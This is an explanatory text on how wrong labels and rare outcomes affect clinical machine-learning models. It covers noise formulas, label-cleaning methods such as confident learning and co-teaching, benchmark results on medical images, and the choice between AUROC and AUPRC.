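Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, 1% of those without it get a positive label ($a$), and 20% of those with it get a negative one ($b$). Among 10,000 patients, the labels look like this:

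| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No disease | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

The recorded rate is 2.58%, and only 62% of the patients recorded as positive have the disease. Patients without the disease are mislabeled at one-twentieth the rate of patients with it, but they account for more than twice as many wrong labels because there are 49 times as many of them.

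Rarity has the same effect with real codes. *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical AI* (Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues, 2026) checked the codes for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, in 619,599 emergency visits. The codes had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 99.7%, and disagreed with the treating team's documented diagnosis in 0.31% of visits. But the condition was present in only about 0.7% of visits, so 27.6% of the positive codes were wrong. The study compared the codes with the team's diagnosis, so these error rates don't include any misdiagnoses by the team.

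The formula also applies to individual predictions. With the error rates in the table, a patient with a true risk of 0.1% has a recorded risk of 1.1%, and a patient with a true risk of 50% has a recorded risk of 40.5%. A model that learns the recorded risks therefore overestimates low risks, by a factor of ten for the first patient, and underestimates high ones. The recorded risk always lies between 1% and 80%, even when the true risk is 0% or 100%.

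Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of damage in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models* by deliberately flipping labels. They trained models on 78,278 recordings from intensive care patients to judge whether a 30-second pulse recording was of good quality. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy fell by up to 30% for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, by 23% for boosted trees, and by less for neural networks.

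Accuracy did not reveal all of the harm. With clean labels, one network gave any recording with a visible fault a nearly zero probability of being good. With only 10% of labels flipped, its predictions became much more scattered, even for faultless recordings. The formula predicts the shift of probabilities away from 0 and 1 but not the scatter, so the network probably also fitted some individual wrong labels.

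Mislabelling bad recordings as good did more harm than mislabelling the same number of good recordings as bad. Ding and colleagues suggest that labelling bad recordings as good undermines the strict definition of a good recording. Class imbalance may also have contributed, because only 30% of the training recordings were bad. Flipping 10,000 labels in one class would affect about 43% of the bad recordings or only 18% of the good ones.

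### When the ranking of patients survives

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all patients and add to less than 1, $p'$ rises whenever $p$ rises. A model that learns the recorded risks perfectly will then rank patients in the right order, even though the risks are wrong. It will need data from more patients to do so, because the noise shrinks the differences between their recorded risks. With the error rates in the table, true risks of 1% and 3% become recorded risks of 1.8% and 3.4%.

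Case-dependent noise can also preserve the ranking. Menon and colleagues proved that it does when the chance of an error depends only on the patient's true risk, peaks near a risk of 50% and falls towards both extremes, and $b - a$ does not grow as the risk rises. Expert readers' errors may roughly fit this description, since experts make more mistakes on difficult cases than on obvious ones.

The ranking can fail when errors depend on something else, such as the hospital. Suppose one hospital codes 5% of its anaemia cases and another codes 50%, and neither codes anaemia in patients who don't have it. A child with a true risk of 10% at the first hospital has a recorded risk of 0.5%, while a child with a true risk of 3% at the second has a recorded risk of 1.5%. If a model's inputs identify the hospital, it will rank the two children in the wrong order, and more training data will reinforce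 the error. The same reversal can occur between groups of patients within one hospital.

Even a correct ranking doesn't tell a ward whom to treat. Suppose doctors treat patients with a risk above 10%, and 5% of labels are wrong in both directions. A true risk of 10% then becomes a recorded risk of 14%, so a ward that applies its usual threshold to the model's predictions will treat too many patients. If $a$ and $b$ are known, analysts can recover the true risk by solving the formula for $p$:

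$$p = \frac{p' - a}{1 - a - b}$$

To estimate the two error rates, they need better labels for at least some of the patients.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in the test set can make a good model look bad. In the example with 10,000 patients, a perfect model would flag all 200 patients with the disease and nobody else. But the test set labels 258 patients as positive, and 98 of them are healthy. The model flags only the other 160, so its measured sensitivity is 62%.

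Chavoshi and colleagues simulated this problem for labels that language models extract from radiology reports. In 10,000 simulated cases, 10% of them with the disease, labels with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity reduced a perfect model's measured sensitivity to about 53%. (The abstract gives this result for 95% specificity, but the correct figure at that specificity is 69%.) The measured specificity stayed above 98%. When 90% of cases had the disease, labels that missed a tenth of the diseased cases instead reduced the measured specificity to about 53%. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore advise prioritising specificity when labelling rare findings.

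The AUROC suffers as well. A pair made up of one recorded positive and one recorded negative may really contain two patients with the disease, two without it, or one of each with their labels swapped. A formula in Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, gives the combined effect of such pairs. If PPV and NPV are the shares of positive and negative labels that are right, then

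$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

In the same example, the labels have a PPV of 0.62 and an NPV of 0.996, so a model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score about 0.75, and even a perfect model would score only 0.81. Two models tested on the same labels should still rank in the right order if the test set is large enough, but the measured difference in AUROC shrinks by more than a third.

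These calculations assume that, among patients with the same true status, labelling errors are independent of the model's predictions. If the model reproduces the labelling errors, its measured performance can be too high. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* warns that a model may score well against flawed X-ray labels but fail when tested against radiologists' consensus.

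The codes for acute coronary syndrome could cause this problem too. In 80.3% of the false positives that Amponsah and colleagues found, doctors had suspected the condition and later ruled it out. These patients probably resembled real cases, so a model trained on the codes would tend to predict a high risk for them, and a test against the same codes would count those predictions as correct. The test would then partly measure how well the model predicts doctors' suspicions. Amponsah and colleagues do consider the codes suitable for training a screening model, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

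## Can wrong labels be found and corrected?

An analyst who knows the error rates $a$ and $b$ can correct a model's predicted risks, but not the label of any particular patient. Someone has to review the case to do that, and few hospitals can pay experts to review a whole dataset. Researchers have therefore developed programs that pick out suspicious labels for checking, and training methods that limit the harm from wrong labels that remain.

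### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, compare each recorded label with the prediction of a model that did not learn from that patient. They get such predictions by cross-validation. In this invented example, ten patients have these predicted risks of sepsis:

| Patients | Recorded label | Predicted risk of sepsis | Probable true class |
|---|---|---|---|
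| Three | Sepsis | 90%, 80%, 70% | Sepsis |
| One | Sepsis | 20% | No sepsis (suspect label) |
| Four | No sepsis | 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% | No sepsis |
| One | No sepsis | 30% | Not counted |
| Mrs Diallo | No sepsis | 70% | Sepsis (suspect label) |

The method first sets a threshold for each label by averaging the probability the model gives that label across the patients who have it. For "sepsis" this is the average of 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%, or 65%. For "no sepsis" it is 73%. A patient counts as probably septic if the predicted risk of sepsis is at least 65%, and as probably not septic if the predicted chance of no sepsis is at least 73%. The patient with a 30% risk meets neither threshold.

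The method also uses the counts to estimate the error rates. Six patients are labelled "no sepsis" but the method counted only five of them, so it scales those counts up to six, which gives 4.8 patients without sepsis and 1.2 with it. Adding the four patients labelled "sepsis" (three with sepsis and one without) gives 4.2 patients with sepsis, of whom 1.2 have the wrong label ($b$ = 29%), and 5.8 without it, of whom one has the wrong label ($a$ = 17%). The analyst can delete the two suspect cases or ask a doctor to check them.

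Separate thresholds for each class help when a disease is rare. If patients labelled septic have an average predicted risk of only 15%, the method can flag a "no sepsis" label at a risk of 20%, which a fixed cut-off of 50% would miss. But if the predictions are calibrated to the true outcomes, four out of five patients at that risk don't have sepsis. Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds the errors exactly, but they assume that the ideal prediction depends only on a patient's true class. This is plausible for recognising a dog in a photograph but much less so for forecasting a patient's outcome. Of 100 patients with a 5% risk of death, about five will die, and their labels are correct despite the low predicted risk.

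In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), confident learning separated wrong labels from right ones on small photographs of everyday things with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.998. It estimated the error rate at 70% to 101% of the true rate. It does less well on medical images, where, according to *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, it misses many wrong labels, particularly when label noise has already damaged the model whose predictions it uses.

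That paper's own detector uses the numbers a network computes just before its final prediction, because the last layers are the most likely to have fitted wrong labels. For each label, the detector fits a bell-shaped distribution to these numbers. It then flags any image whose numbers match the other label's distribution much better than that of its own label. In one example, further training on the corrected labels cut test errors by 33.8%.

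Errors that follow a rule are much harder to find. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited 400,000 labels of scanned documents. Nobody had clearly defined the categories, so the same mistakes recurred throughout. A model trained on these labels learned the mistakes as if they were correct and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. Only human review could establish the error rate. A hospital that never codes mild anaemia would cause the same problem.

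### Training with wrong labels

A *noise transition matrix* lists the chance that each true class receives each label. With two classes it contains only the two error rates and their complements:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-a & a \\ b & 1-b \end{pmatrix}$$

The network predicts the true risk $p$, and the software uses $a$ and $b$ to convert it to the recorded risk $p'$. Training compares $p'$ with the recorded label, so the network doesn't have to reproduce labeling errors in its prediction of $p$.

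The matrix is hard to estimate. For five grades of eye disease, it contains 20 unknown error rates. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) tried this correction on images of handwritten digits with deliberately altered labels. With 20% random noise, it reached 98.8% accuracy, against 94.1% for standard training. When they changed 45% of each digit's labels to one particular other digit, its accuracy was 0.24%, far worse than guessing. Presumably the estimated matrix had swapped each digit with its substitute. A single matrix also assumes the same error rates everywhere, so it cannot represent two hospitals with different coding habits.

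*Robust losses* change the penalty for a poor fit instead. Standard training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label. This penalty is 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. It has no upper limit, so a few wrong labels can distort the model considerably. *Symmetric cross-entropy* (SCE) adds a second penalty with a fixed maximum, which reduces the relative influence of the labels that fit worst.

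*Label smoothing* replaces labels of 0 and 1 with, say, 0.05 and 0.95, so pushing predictions all the way to 0 or 1 no longer reduces the network's training loss. It also distorts calibration. Training on the softened labels is equivalent, on average, to flipping 5% of the labels in each class, so a model that fits them perfectly predicts a 5.9% risk for a patient whose true risk is 1%.

Neural networks learn simple patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels later, so a case with a high loss (a large penalty) early in training is more likely to have a wrong label. *Co-teaching*, developed by Han and colleagues, uses this to train two networks together. From each small batch of cases, each network picks those with the lowest loss and passes them to the other, which learns only from these. A single network that chose its own cases would keep reinforcing its mistakes, but two networks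 that start differently can filter out different errors. The networks keep every case at first, then discard more over ten rounds of training until the discarded share equals the share of labels that are wrong, which the developer has to know or estimate. With half of the digit labels replaced at random, co-teaching raised accuracy from 66% to 91%.

*DivideMix* keeps the suspect cases but ignores their labels. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses, which gives each case a probability $w$ of belonging to the low-loss group. Cases with a $w$ of at least 0.5 usually keep their labels, softened by the network's own prediction $p$:

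$$\text{new label} = w \times \text{old label} + (1-w) \times p$$

A positive case with a $w$ of 0.8 and a prediction of 0.4 gets a label of 0.88. The other cases lose their labels, and the average of two networks' predictions becomes their provisional label. As in co-teaching, each network trains on the division that the other made.

### Results on medical images

These methods come mostly from research on everyday images. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten of them in the LNMBench benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*. Two estimate a transition matrix (T-Revision and VolMinNet), two limit how closely the network fits the labels (SCE and CDR), and four are from the co-teaching family (Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR). The last two, DivideMix and DISC, also reuse the cases they reject, and DISC relabels some of them.

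The seven datasets cover six kinds of image: tissue slides, skin photographs, microscope images of blood cells, CT scans, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Ma and colleagues added errors to four of the datasets at rates of 20%, 50% and 90%. Some errors were random, while others were case-dependent, meaning that a separate network's predictions determined which wrong label an image was likely to get. The other three had real errors. In DRTiD, for example, community health workers had graded retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, and an expert consensus supplied the correct grades.

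The table gives the accuracy (%) of some of the methods, averaged over the last five rounds of training. The first three columns are for tissue slides with case-dependent errors.

| Method | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 90% wrong | DRTiD (retina) | Kaggle DR+ (retina) | CheXpert (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86 | 57 | 15 | 46 | 66 | 37 |
| VolMinNet | 85 | 54 | 14 | 48 | 54 | 29 |
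| SCE | 87 | 56 | 16 | 56 | 66 | 40 |
| CDR | 89 | 59 | 16 | 51 | 68 | 38 |
| Co-teaching | 90 | 87 | 16 | 38 | 62 | 35 |
| DISC | 88 | 82 | 5 | 45 | 54 | 31 |
| DivideMix | 90 | 82 | 8 | 41 | 54 | 21 |
| DISC with MedSSL | – | – | – | 57 | 68 | 41 |
| DivideMix with MedSSL | – | – | – | 51 | 63 | 35 |

With 20% of labels wrong, the choice of method made little difference on the tissue slides. With 50% wrong, co-teaching, the related method CoDis, DISC and DivideMix all did far better than standard training. With 90% wrong, every method failed. On real errors, the ranking was almost reversed. SCE and CDR came first, and co-teaching, DISC and DivideMix did worse than standard training on all three datasets. Co-teaching and DISC ranked highest on average across the three noise patterns, but that average is of little use to a hospital because two of the patterns are artificial. Co-teaching also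 had an advantage on artificial noise because it was given the true noise rate.

These figures understate how well standard training can do, because they come from the last rounds, when the model has memorised many wrong labels. Ma and colleagues also report accuracy at the round that scored best on a validation set with noisy labels. Any developer could use such a set to decide when to stop training. With 50% random errors on the tissue slides, standard training then reached 93% instead of 52%, and beat co-teaching's 88%. On DRTiD it reached 59%, more than any other method. Stopping early didn't help on CheXpert, and with 50% case-dependent errors on the tissue slides co-teaching kept a clear lead (90% against 76%). But stopping early takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth trying before a more complicated method.

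### Why noise filters discard rare diseases

Co-teaching and DivideMix treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but correctly labelled cases of a rare disease have high losses too. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains that networks learn to recognise common classes before rare ones, so the loss no longer shows which labels are likely to be wrong.

In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease. Of the 258 positive labels, 98 are wrong, and 40 patients with the disease are labelled negative. Early in training, a network may give everyone a risk close to 2.6%, the share of labels that are positive. The loss is then about 3.7 for every positive label, right or wrong, and 0.03 for every negative one. If a filter discards the 138 cases with the highest losses, because 138 labels are wrong, it will discard only positive ones. About 86 of these will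 be correct if the network cannot yet distinguish correct positive labels from wrong ones. That leaves 74 correctly labelled examples of the disease instead of 160, and the 40 missed patients remain in the training data with negative labels.

Ma and colleagues saw this with skin lesions. With 20% of the labels wrong, co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common of seven classes. But early in training it discarded all the correctly labelled images of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. To check that imbalance was responsible, they removed images from the tissue-slide dataset until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Co-teaching and DISC had beaten standard training in every class on the original dataset. On the imbalanced version, they still had higher overall accuracy than standard training but did worse on the rare classes.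 CDR, which doesn't discard cases, did better than standard training in every class.

Ma and colleagues' own improvement, MedSSL, modifies DISC and DivideMix in three ways. It uses label smoothing at the start of training, adds the bounded penalty from SCE, and gives each class its own confidence threshold for keeping a label. If class $k$ has $n_k$ images, the threshold is meant to rise with the logarithm of class size:

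$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{rare} + (\lambda_{common} - \lambda_{rare}) \times \frac{\log n_k - \log n_{min}}{\log n_{max} - \log n_{min}}$$

The printed formula has the two limits swapped. With invented limits of 0.5 and 0.9, classes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images would have thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The lower threshold keeps more of the rare cases in training, including some with wrong labels, because it doesn't make rare cases easier to tell apart from mislabelled ones.

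MedSSL improved both methods on all three datasets with real errors, and raised DISC's accuracy on DRTiD from 45% to 57%. But Ma and colleagues call the improvements marginal, and on DRTiD the modified DISC did slightly worse than standard training stopped early (58% against 59%). They tested the three changes together, so the results don't show how much the class-specific thresholds contributed.

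Another way to protect rare classes is to use knowledge of which labels tend to be wrong. *Long-tailed multi-label classification with noisy label of thoracic diseases from chest X-ray* (2023) assumes that a text-reading program's positive labels are reliable and that most errors are among the negatives. Its method therefore keeps every positive label and either ignores the negative labels with the highest losses or treats them as positive.

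This assumption needs checking for each dataset, since positive labels can also be wrong more often than negative ones. In *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026), reviewers re-read 300 pathology reports with positive labels and 300 with negative ones. They overturned 62 of the positive labels and one of the negative ones. A method that treated the positives as correct and changed negatives to positives would have made that dataset worse.

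### What a fixed number of expert reviews can achieve

Replacing suspect labels automatically is cheaper than asking an expert, but it can add new errors. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) warns that correcting a label by looking at similar cases may spread wrong labels among them. In *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), two existing correction methods left about 10% of labels wrong when the errors were random, but 23–28% when the errors depended on the class or the case.

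Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, studied how best to spend a limited number of expert reviews. They rank cases by a score:

$$\text{priority} = \text{loss} - \text{ambiguity}$$

Ambiguity is the entropy of the prediction, which is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. Suppose three X-rays are labelled "healthy". If the model gives the first a 95% chance of disease, its priority is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. At 50% the priority is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and at 5% it is slightly negative, so clear errors come first.

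This order saves work because readers keep reviewing an image until one label has a majority. A clear error needs two reviews, since the first ties with the old label and the second creates a majority for the correct one. An ambiguous image may need many more.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this process on 26,684 chest X-rays, using radiologists' assessments as the truth. The starting labels came largely from a program that had read the patients' records, and 12.6% were wrong. Getting 90% of the labels right requires correcting roughly 700 of them. Reviewers who picked X-rays at random would have to examine about 5,400 to find that many errors. Ranking the X-rays by a standard network's loss cut that number to a third. The ranking left out the ambiguity term because it made little difference with only two classes. In the best case, reviewers had to examine only a quarter as many X-rays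 as with random selection.

In a test on small everyday photographs, 30% of them wrongly labelled, relabelling about a third of the training images raised a standard network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%, or to 70.9% when a better network chose which images to relabel. Perfect labels would have given 73.6%. But a network that had first learned from unlabelled images scored 78.7% before relabelling and 80.3% afterwards. A developer with plenty of unlabelled images may therefore gain more from such pre-training than from expert reviews, although the reviews improved accuracy with or without it.

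Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test or validation set first. In one experiment with case-dependent errors in 40% of these labels, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, while a better one with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored only 45.9%, so a developer would have chosen the worse model. Relabelling a tenth of the cases brought the two scores level, and relabelling a fifth gave the better model the higher score.

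Reviewers shouldn't know the original labels. In *Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, a study of posture measurements, two experts reassessed the test cases that confident learning had flagged, without seeing the original labels. If they disagreed, a third expert joined them and the majority decided.

Reviewing only the flagged cases in a test set misses label errors that the model has learned to reproduce, because those cases are not flagged. The model's measured performance then remains too high. Bernhardt and colleagues advise against using the model under evaluation to choose which cases to review. Reviewing a random sample as well gives an estimate of how many errors the ranking has missed.

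Language models can do part of the reviewing if they hand off the hard cases. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used them to recompute the answers to 1,047 test questions on medical calculations, and accepted a new answer only when a large majority of runs agreed. The runs reached that level of agreement on 887 questions, leaving the other 160 unresolved. At least 27.3% of all the original answers were probably wrong.

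### When experts disagree

A second opinion can also be wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues assume that the majority is right, but acknowledge that this can fail when readers differ in experience. An alternative statistical method treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each reader's error rates. It starts from the majority vote, measures how often each reader departs from it, gives the more reliable readers more weight, and repeats until the labels stop changing.

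Suppose two readers who are right 70% of the time see a tumour on a scan, and a third who is right 95% of the time does not. If half of such scans show a tumour, the odds that this one does are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95) = 0.29, a probability of 22%, so the third reader's judgement outweighs the other two. This assumes that the readers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they trained together or if the scan is misleading.

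Estimating each clinician's error rates takes many cases. For small datasets, Montani and Cappozzo (2025), in *Stacking Model-Based Classifiers for Dealing With Multiple Sets of Noisy Labels*, train a separate simple model on each clinician's labels and take a weighted average of the models' parameters. The weights can come from a subset of patients who had a definitive test, from the clinicians' known expertise, or from the labels themselves. They applied this method to seven clinicians' opinions on gastrointestinal lesions. The method avoids choosing one "true" label for each patient, and would also suit data like the records that 11 intensive care consultants graded so differently.

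Sometimes a minority of reviewers notices something the others missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), medical professionals checked sections of chatbot answers that already showed some sign of an error. They found errors in 65% of the sections at first, and in another 20% after reading comments about possible errors. A vote taken before they read the comments would have recorded many of the sections in that additional 20% as correct.

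Other cases may have no single right answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) compared the majority verdict of three AI models on questions about patients' records with a clinician's verdict. The two matched in all 46 cases where the models were unanimous, but in only 18 of 24 where the models split two to one. Clinicians also agreed least with each other on the cases where the models were not unanimous. Recording such a case as a plain yes or no trains a model to be more certain than the experts are. Recording the share of experts who said yes, such as 0.67 for two out of three, preserves the disagreement, and most training methods can use such labels directly.

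## What does a rare outcome do to a model and its scores?

Even when every label is correct, a rare outcome causes three problems. First, the model has few cases to learn from. Second, software that flags patients only above a predicted risk of 50% may flag nobody. Third, some common scores look very good or very bad mostly because the outcome is rare. People often call all three problems "class imbalance", but more data helps mainly with the first, and a different threshold helps only with the second.

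### Few cases to learn from

Suppose two hospitals want to predict death after an operation, and 1% of patients die at each. The small hospital has records of 2,000 patients, including 20 deaths, and the large one has 200,000, including 2,000 deaths. The large hospital can learn far more because it has more deaths to learn from, even though the ratio is the same.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when an outcome is rare, the precision of a logistic regression depends on the number of events (patients with the outcome), not on the total number of patients. For a single predictor that is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, Wang's formula for the standard error of the slope simplifies to

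$$SE(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{events}}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.22 at the small hospital and 0.022 at the large one. If an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor really multiplies the odds of death by 1.65, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 1.06 to 2.6 at the small hospital and from 1.58 to 1.72 at the large one. The small hospital's interval only just excludes 1, which would mean the predictor has no effect. Adding 198,000 survivors and no deaths to that hospital's records would make deaths 100 times rarer but leave the standard error almost unchanged.

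Real records show a similar pattern. *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020) plotted AUROC against the amount of training data for many outcomes. The curves levelled off at more consistent points when plotted against the number of events instead of the number of patients. A lack of cases also affects random forests. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* used simulations with 10% of patients in the rarer class to examine how well a forest's importance scores separated useful predictors from useless ones. Imbalance hardly affected this separation with 1,000 patients (100 cases), but made it considerably worse with 100 patients (10 cases).

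### A threshold that nobody reaches

Many programs classify a patient as positive when the predicted risk exceeds 50%. If only 1% of patients have the disease, a calibrated model will rarely predict a risk that high. In this invented example, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.90 makes predictions for 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. Its scores are normally distributed in both sick and healthy patients, with the same spread in each group.

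| Decision threshold | Sick patients flagged (of 100) | Healthy patients flagged (of 9,900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 99.0% |
| 10% | 34 | 128 | 98.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 343 | 96.1% |
| 1% | 82 | 1,806 | 81.8% |

At the default threshold, the model misses 95 of the 100 sick patients, although it ranks patients equally well in every row. A similar model with an AUROC of 0.80 would flag nobody at a 50% threshold.

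*Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* reports the same contrast in simulations. As imbalance grew, the classifiers assigned most samples to the larger class, and their sensitivity (the share of the rarer class they identified) fell rapidly, while the AUROC fell only slightly. A developer who looks only at sensitivity might conclude that such a model has learned nothing, when it may only need a lower threshold.

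### Accuracy and false alarms

Accuracy in the table is highest where the model is least useful. A model that flags nobody is also 99% accurate, because 99% of the patients are healthy.

Van Calster and colleagues call a measure *improper* if a wrong model can be expected to score better than one that predicts the true risks. Accuracy is improper at most thresholds that doctors would use. If the ward treats patients with a risk above 10%, the model in the table has an accuracy of 98.1%. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would put every patient below the threshold and raise accuracy to 99.0%. Net benefit, which weighs detected cases against false alarms, would fall from 0.002 to zero.

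Balanced accuracy avoids this trap, since a model that flags nobody scores only 50%. But it can make a model look more useful than it is. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90% however rare the disease is. Among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 1%, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or 8.3%, are right. In general, with prevalence $p$,

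$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

With the same test, 90% of alarms would be correct at a prevalence of 50%, 50% at a prevalence of 10%, and 0.9% at a prevalence of 0.1%. The test could therefore work well in a specialist clinic but produce mostly false alarms in general practice. False positive labels accumulate in a rare class for the same reason. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that detects early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that even a low false-positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of alarms.

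A model with a precision of 8.3% can still be useful. Patients with an alarm have a risk of 8.3%, compared with 1% for all patients and 0.1% for those without an alarm. Eleven false alarms for each detected case may be acceptable if the next step is a blood test, but probably not if it is surgery.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

The AUROC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, consider this a weakness. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Its AUROC was 0.80 both times. At a threshold that caught half of the positives, it produced 160 false alarms with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000, so precision fell from about 75% to 25%. A precision-recall plot shows this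 drop, but a ROC plot looks the same for both datasets.

They also tested five programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, which help to regulate other genes. Only 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, but the AUPRCs ranged from just 0.015 to 0.106. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, while the one with the highest AUPRC (0.106) had an AUROC of 0.772. A laboratory that can check only the top few candidates would have good reason to choose the second program. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a similar example, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision (a common estimate of the AUPRC) of 0.32.

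A low AUPRC doesn't necessarily mean a poor model. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.008 for the worm genome. *CODE-II* (2025), a paper on a large collection of electrocardiograms, therefore compares the AUPRC with the prevalence, and describes an AUPRC of 0.60 at a prevalence of 5% as 12 times better than chance. But at a prevalence of 50%, even a perfect model would be only twice as good as chance by this measure. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence, subtracting it and rescaling, but none of these made AUPRCs comparable between datasets.

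Richardson and colleagues also simulated classifiers of fixed skill at prevalences of 1%, 10% and 50%. The AUROC stayed the same while the AUPRC changed drastically. In their view, Saito and Rehmsmeier's classifier did not get worse in the second dataset, which had ten times as many negative cases as the first. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the lower precision from the ROC curve. Van Calster and colleagues likewise see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They object that the AUPRC does not directly count true negatives, even though sparing healthy patients unnecessary treatment is usually a benefit.

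Additional healthy patients can still inflate the AUROC if they are easy to recognise. Suppose a sepsis model has an AUROC of 0.80 among 100 septic and 900 other intensive care patients. If the developers add 9,000 people with sprained ankles, all of whom score below every septic patient, the AUROC rises to 0.98. The AUPRC and the model's usefulness in intensive care don't change. Richardson and colleagues demonstrated this effect on real antibody data. They attribute it to the easier task, not to imbalance itself, but the two can easily occur together in a hospital dataset.

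McDermott and colleagues asked which errors each measure penalises most. Let $t$ be the score of a random patient with the outcome, $FPR(t)$ the share of healthy patients who score above $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of all patients who do. They proved that

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - E[FPR(t)]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,E\!\left[\frac{FPR(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

The AUPRC divides by $F(t)$, which is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there count for more. Suppose two of 100 patients have a disease, and a model ranks them 2nd and 20th. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its AUPRC is 0.30. Moving either patient up one place, past a healthy patient, raises the AUROC by 0.005. The AUPRC rises to 0.55 if the first patient moves up, but only to 0.303 if the second does.

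Correcting a ranking error raises the AUPRC more when the error is near the top of the ranking, which matters when groups differ in prevalence. A calibrated model gives lower scores on average to a group in which the disease is rarer, so that group's patients tend to rank lower. This helps to explain why selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the group with more cases in the simulation by McDermott and colleagues. They also proved that if the model is calibrated for the low-prevalence group, and the outcome is rare enough there, the single correction that raises the AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two patients from the high-prevalence group.

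The proof covers an extreme case, and the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. McDermott and colleagues tested four real datasets, only one of them clinical, and found a mild effect. The groups' outcome rates differed much less in those datasets than in the simulation.

They recommend the AUROC for comparing models without a specific use in mind, for screening where a missed case is harmful, and for sharing scarce resources fairly between groups. They recommend the AUPRC where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for costly laboratory tests. Their search found 424 papers claiming that the AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

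When only the top of the ranking matters, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a certain false-positive rate, such as 10%. This limit may be too high for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 1%, a model that finds every case at a 10% false-positive rate still produces about ten false alarms per case. A ward can't work out how many alarms to expect from any of these areas alone, because the number depends on the prevalence and the threshold the ward will use.

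### Emergency and intensive care records

*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2025) measured how model performance changes with imbalance in two American databases. MIMIC-IV-ED covers about 425,000 emergency department stays in Boston, and eICU covers about 200,000 intensive care stays at many hospitals. The seven tasks included predicting a patient's main diagnosis, length of stay and destination on leaving.

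They compared 18 classifier configurations. Sixteen were decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and TabNet (a neural network for tables), each trained once without class weights and once with each of three weighting schemes. The other two were TabPFN and TabICL, which are *tabular foundation models*. Developers train these in advance on many artificial tables, about 130 million for TabPFN. The model then uses a hospital's labelled records as examples to make predictions for new patients without further training.

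The main score was *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a diagnosis with 50 patients counts as much as one with 5,000. Brima and Atemkeng varied the imbalance by changing the minimum number of patients a class needed to stay in the dataset. Raising the minimum removed the rarer classes.

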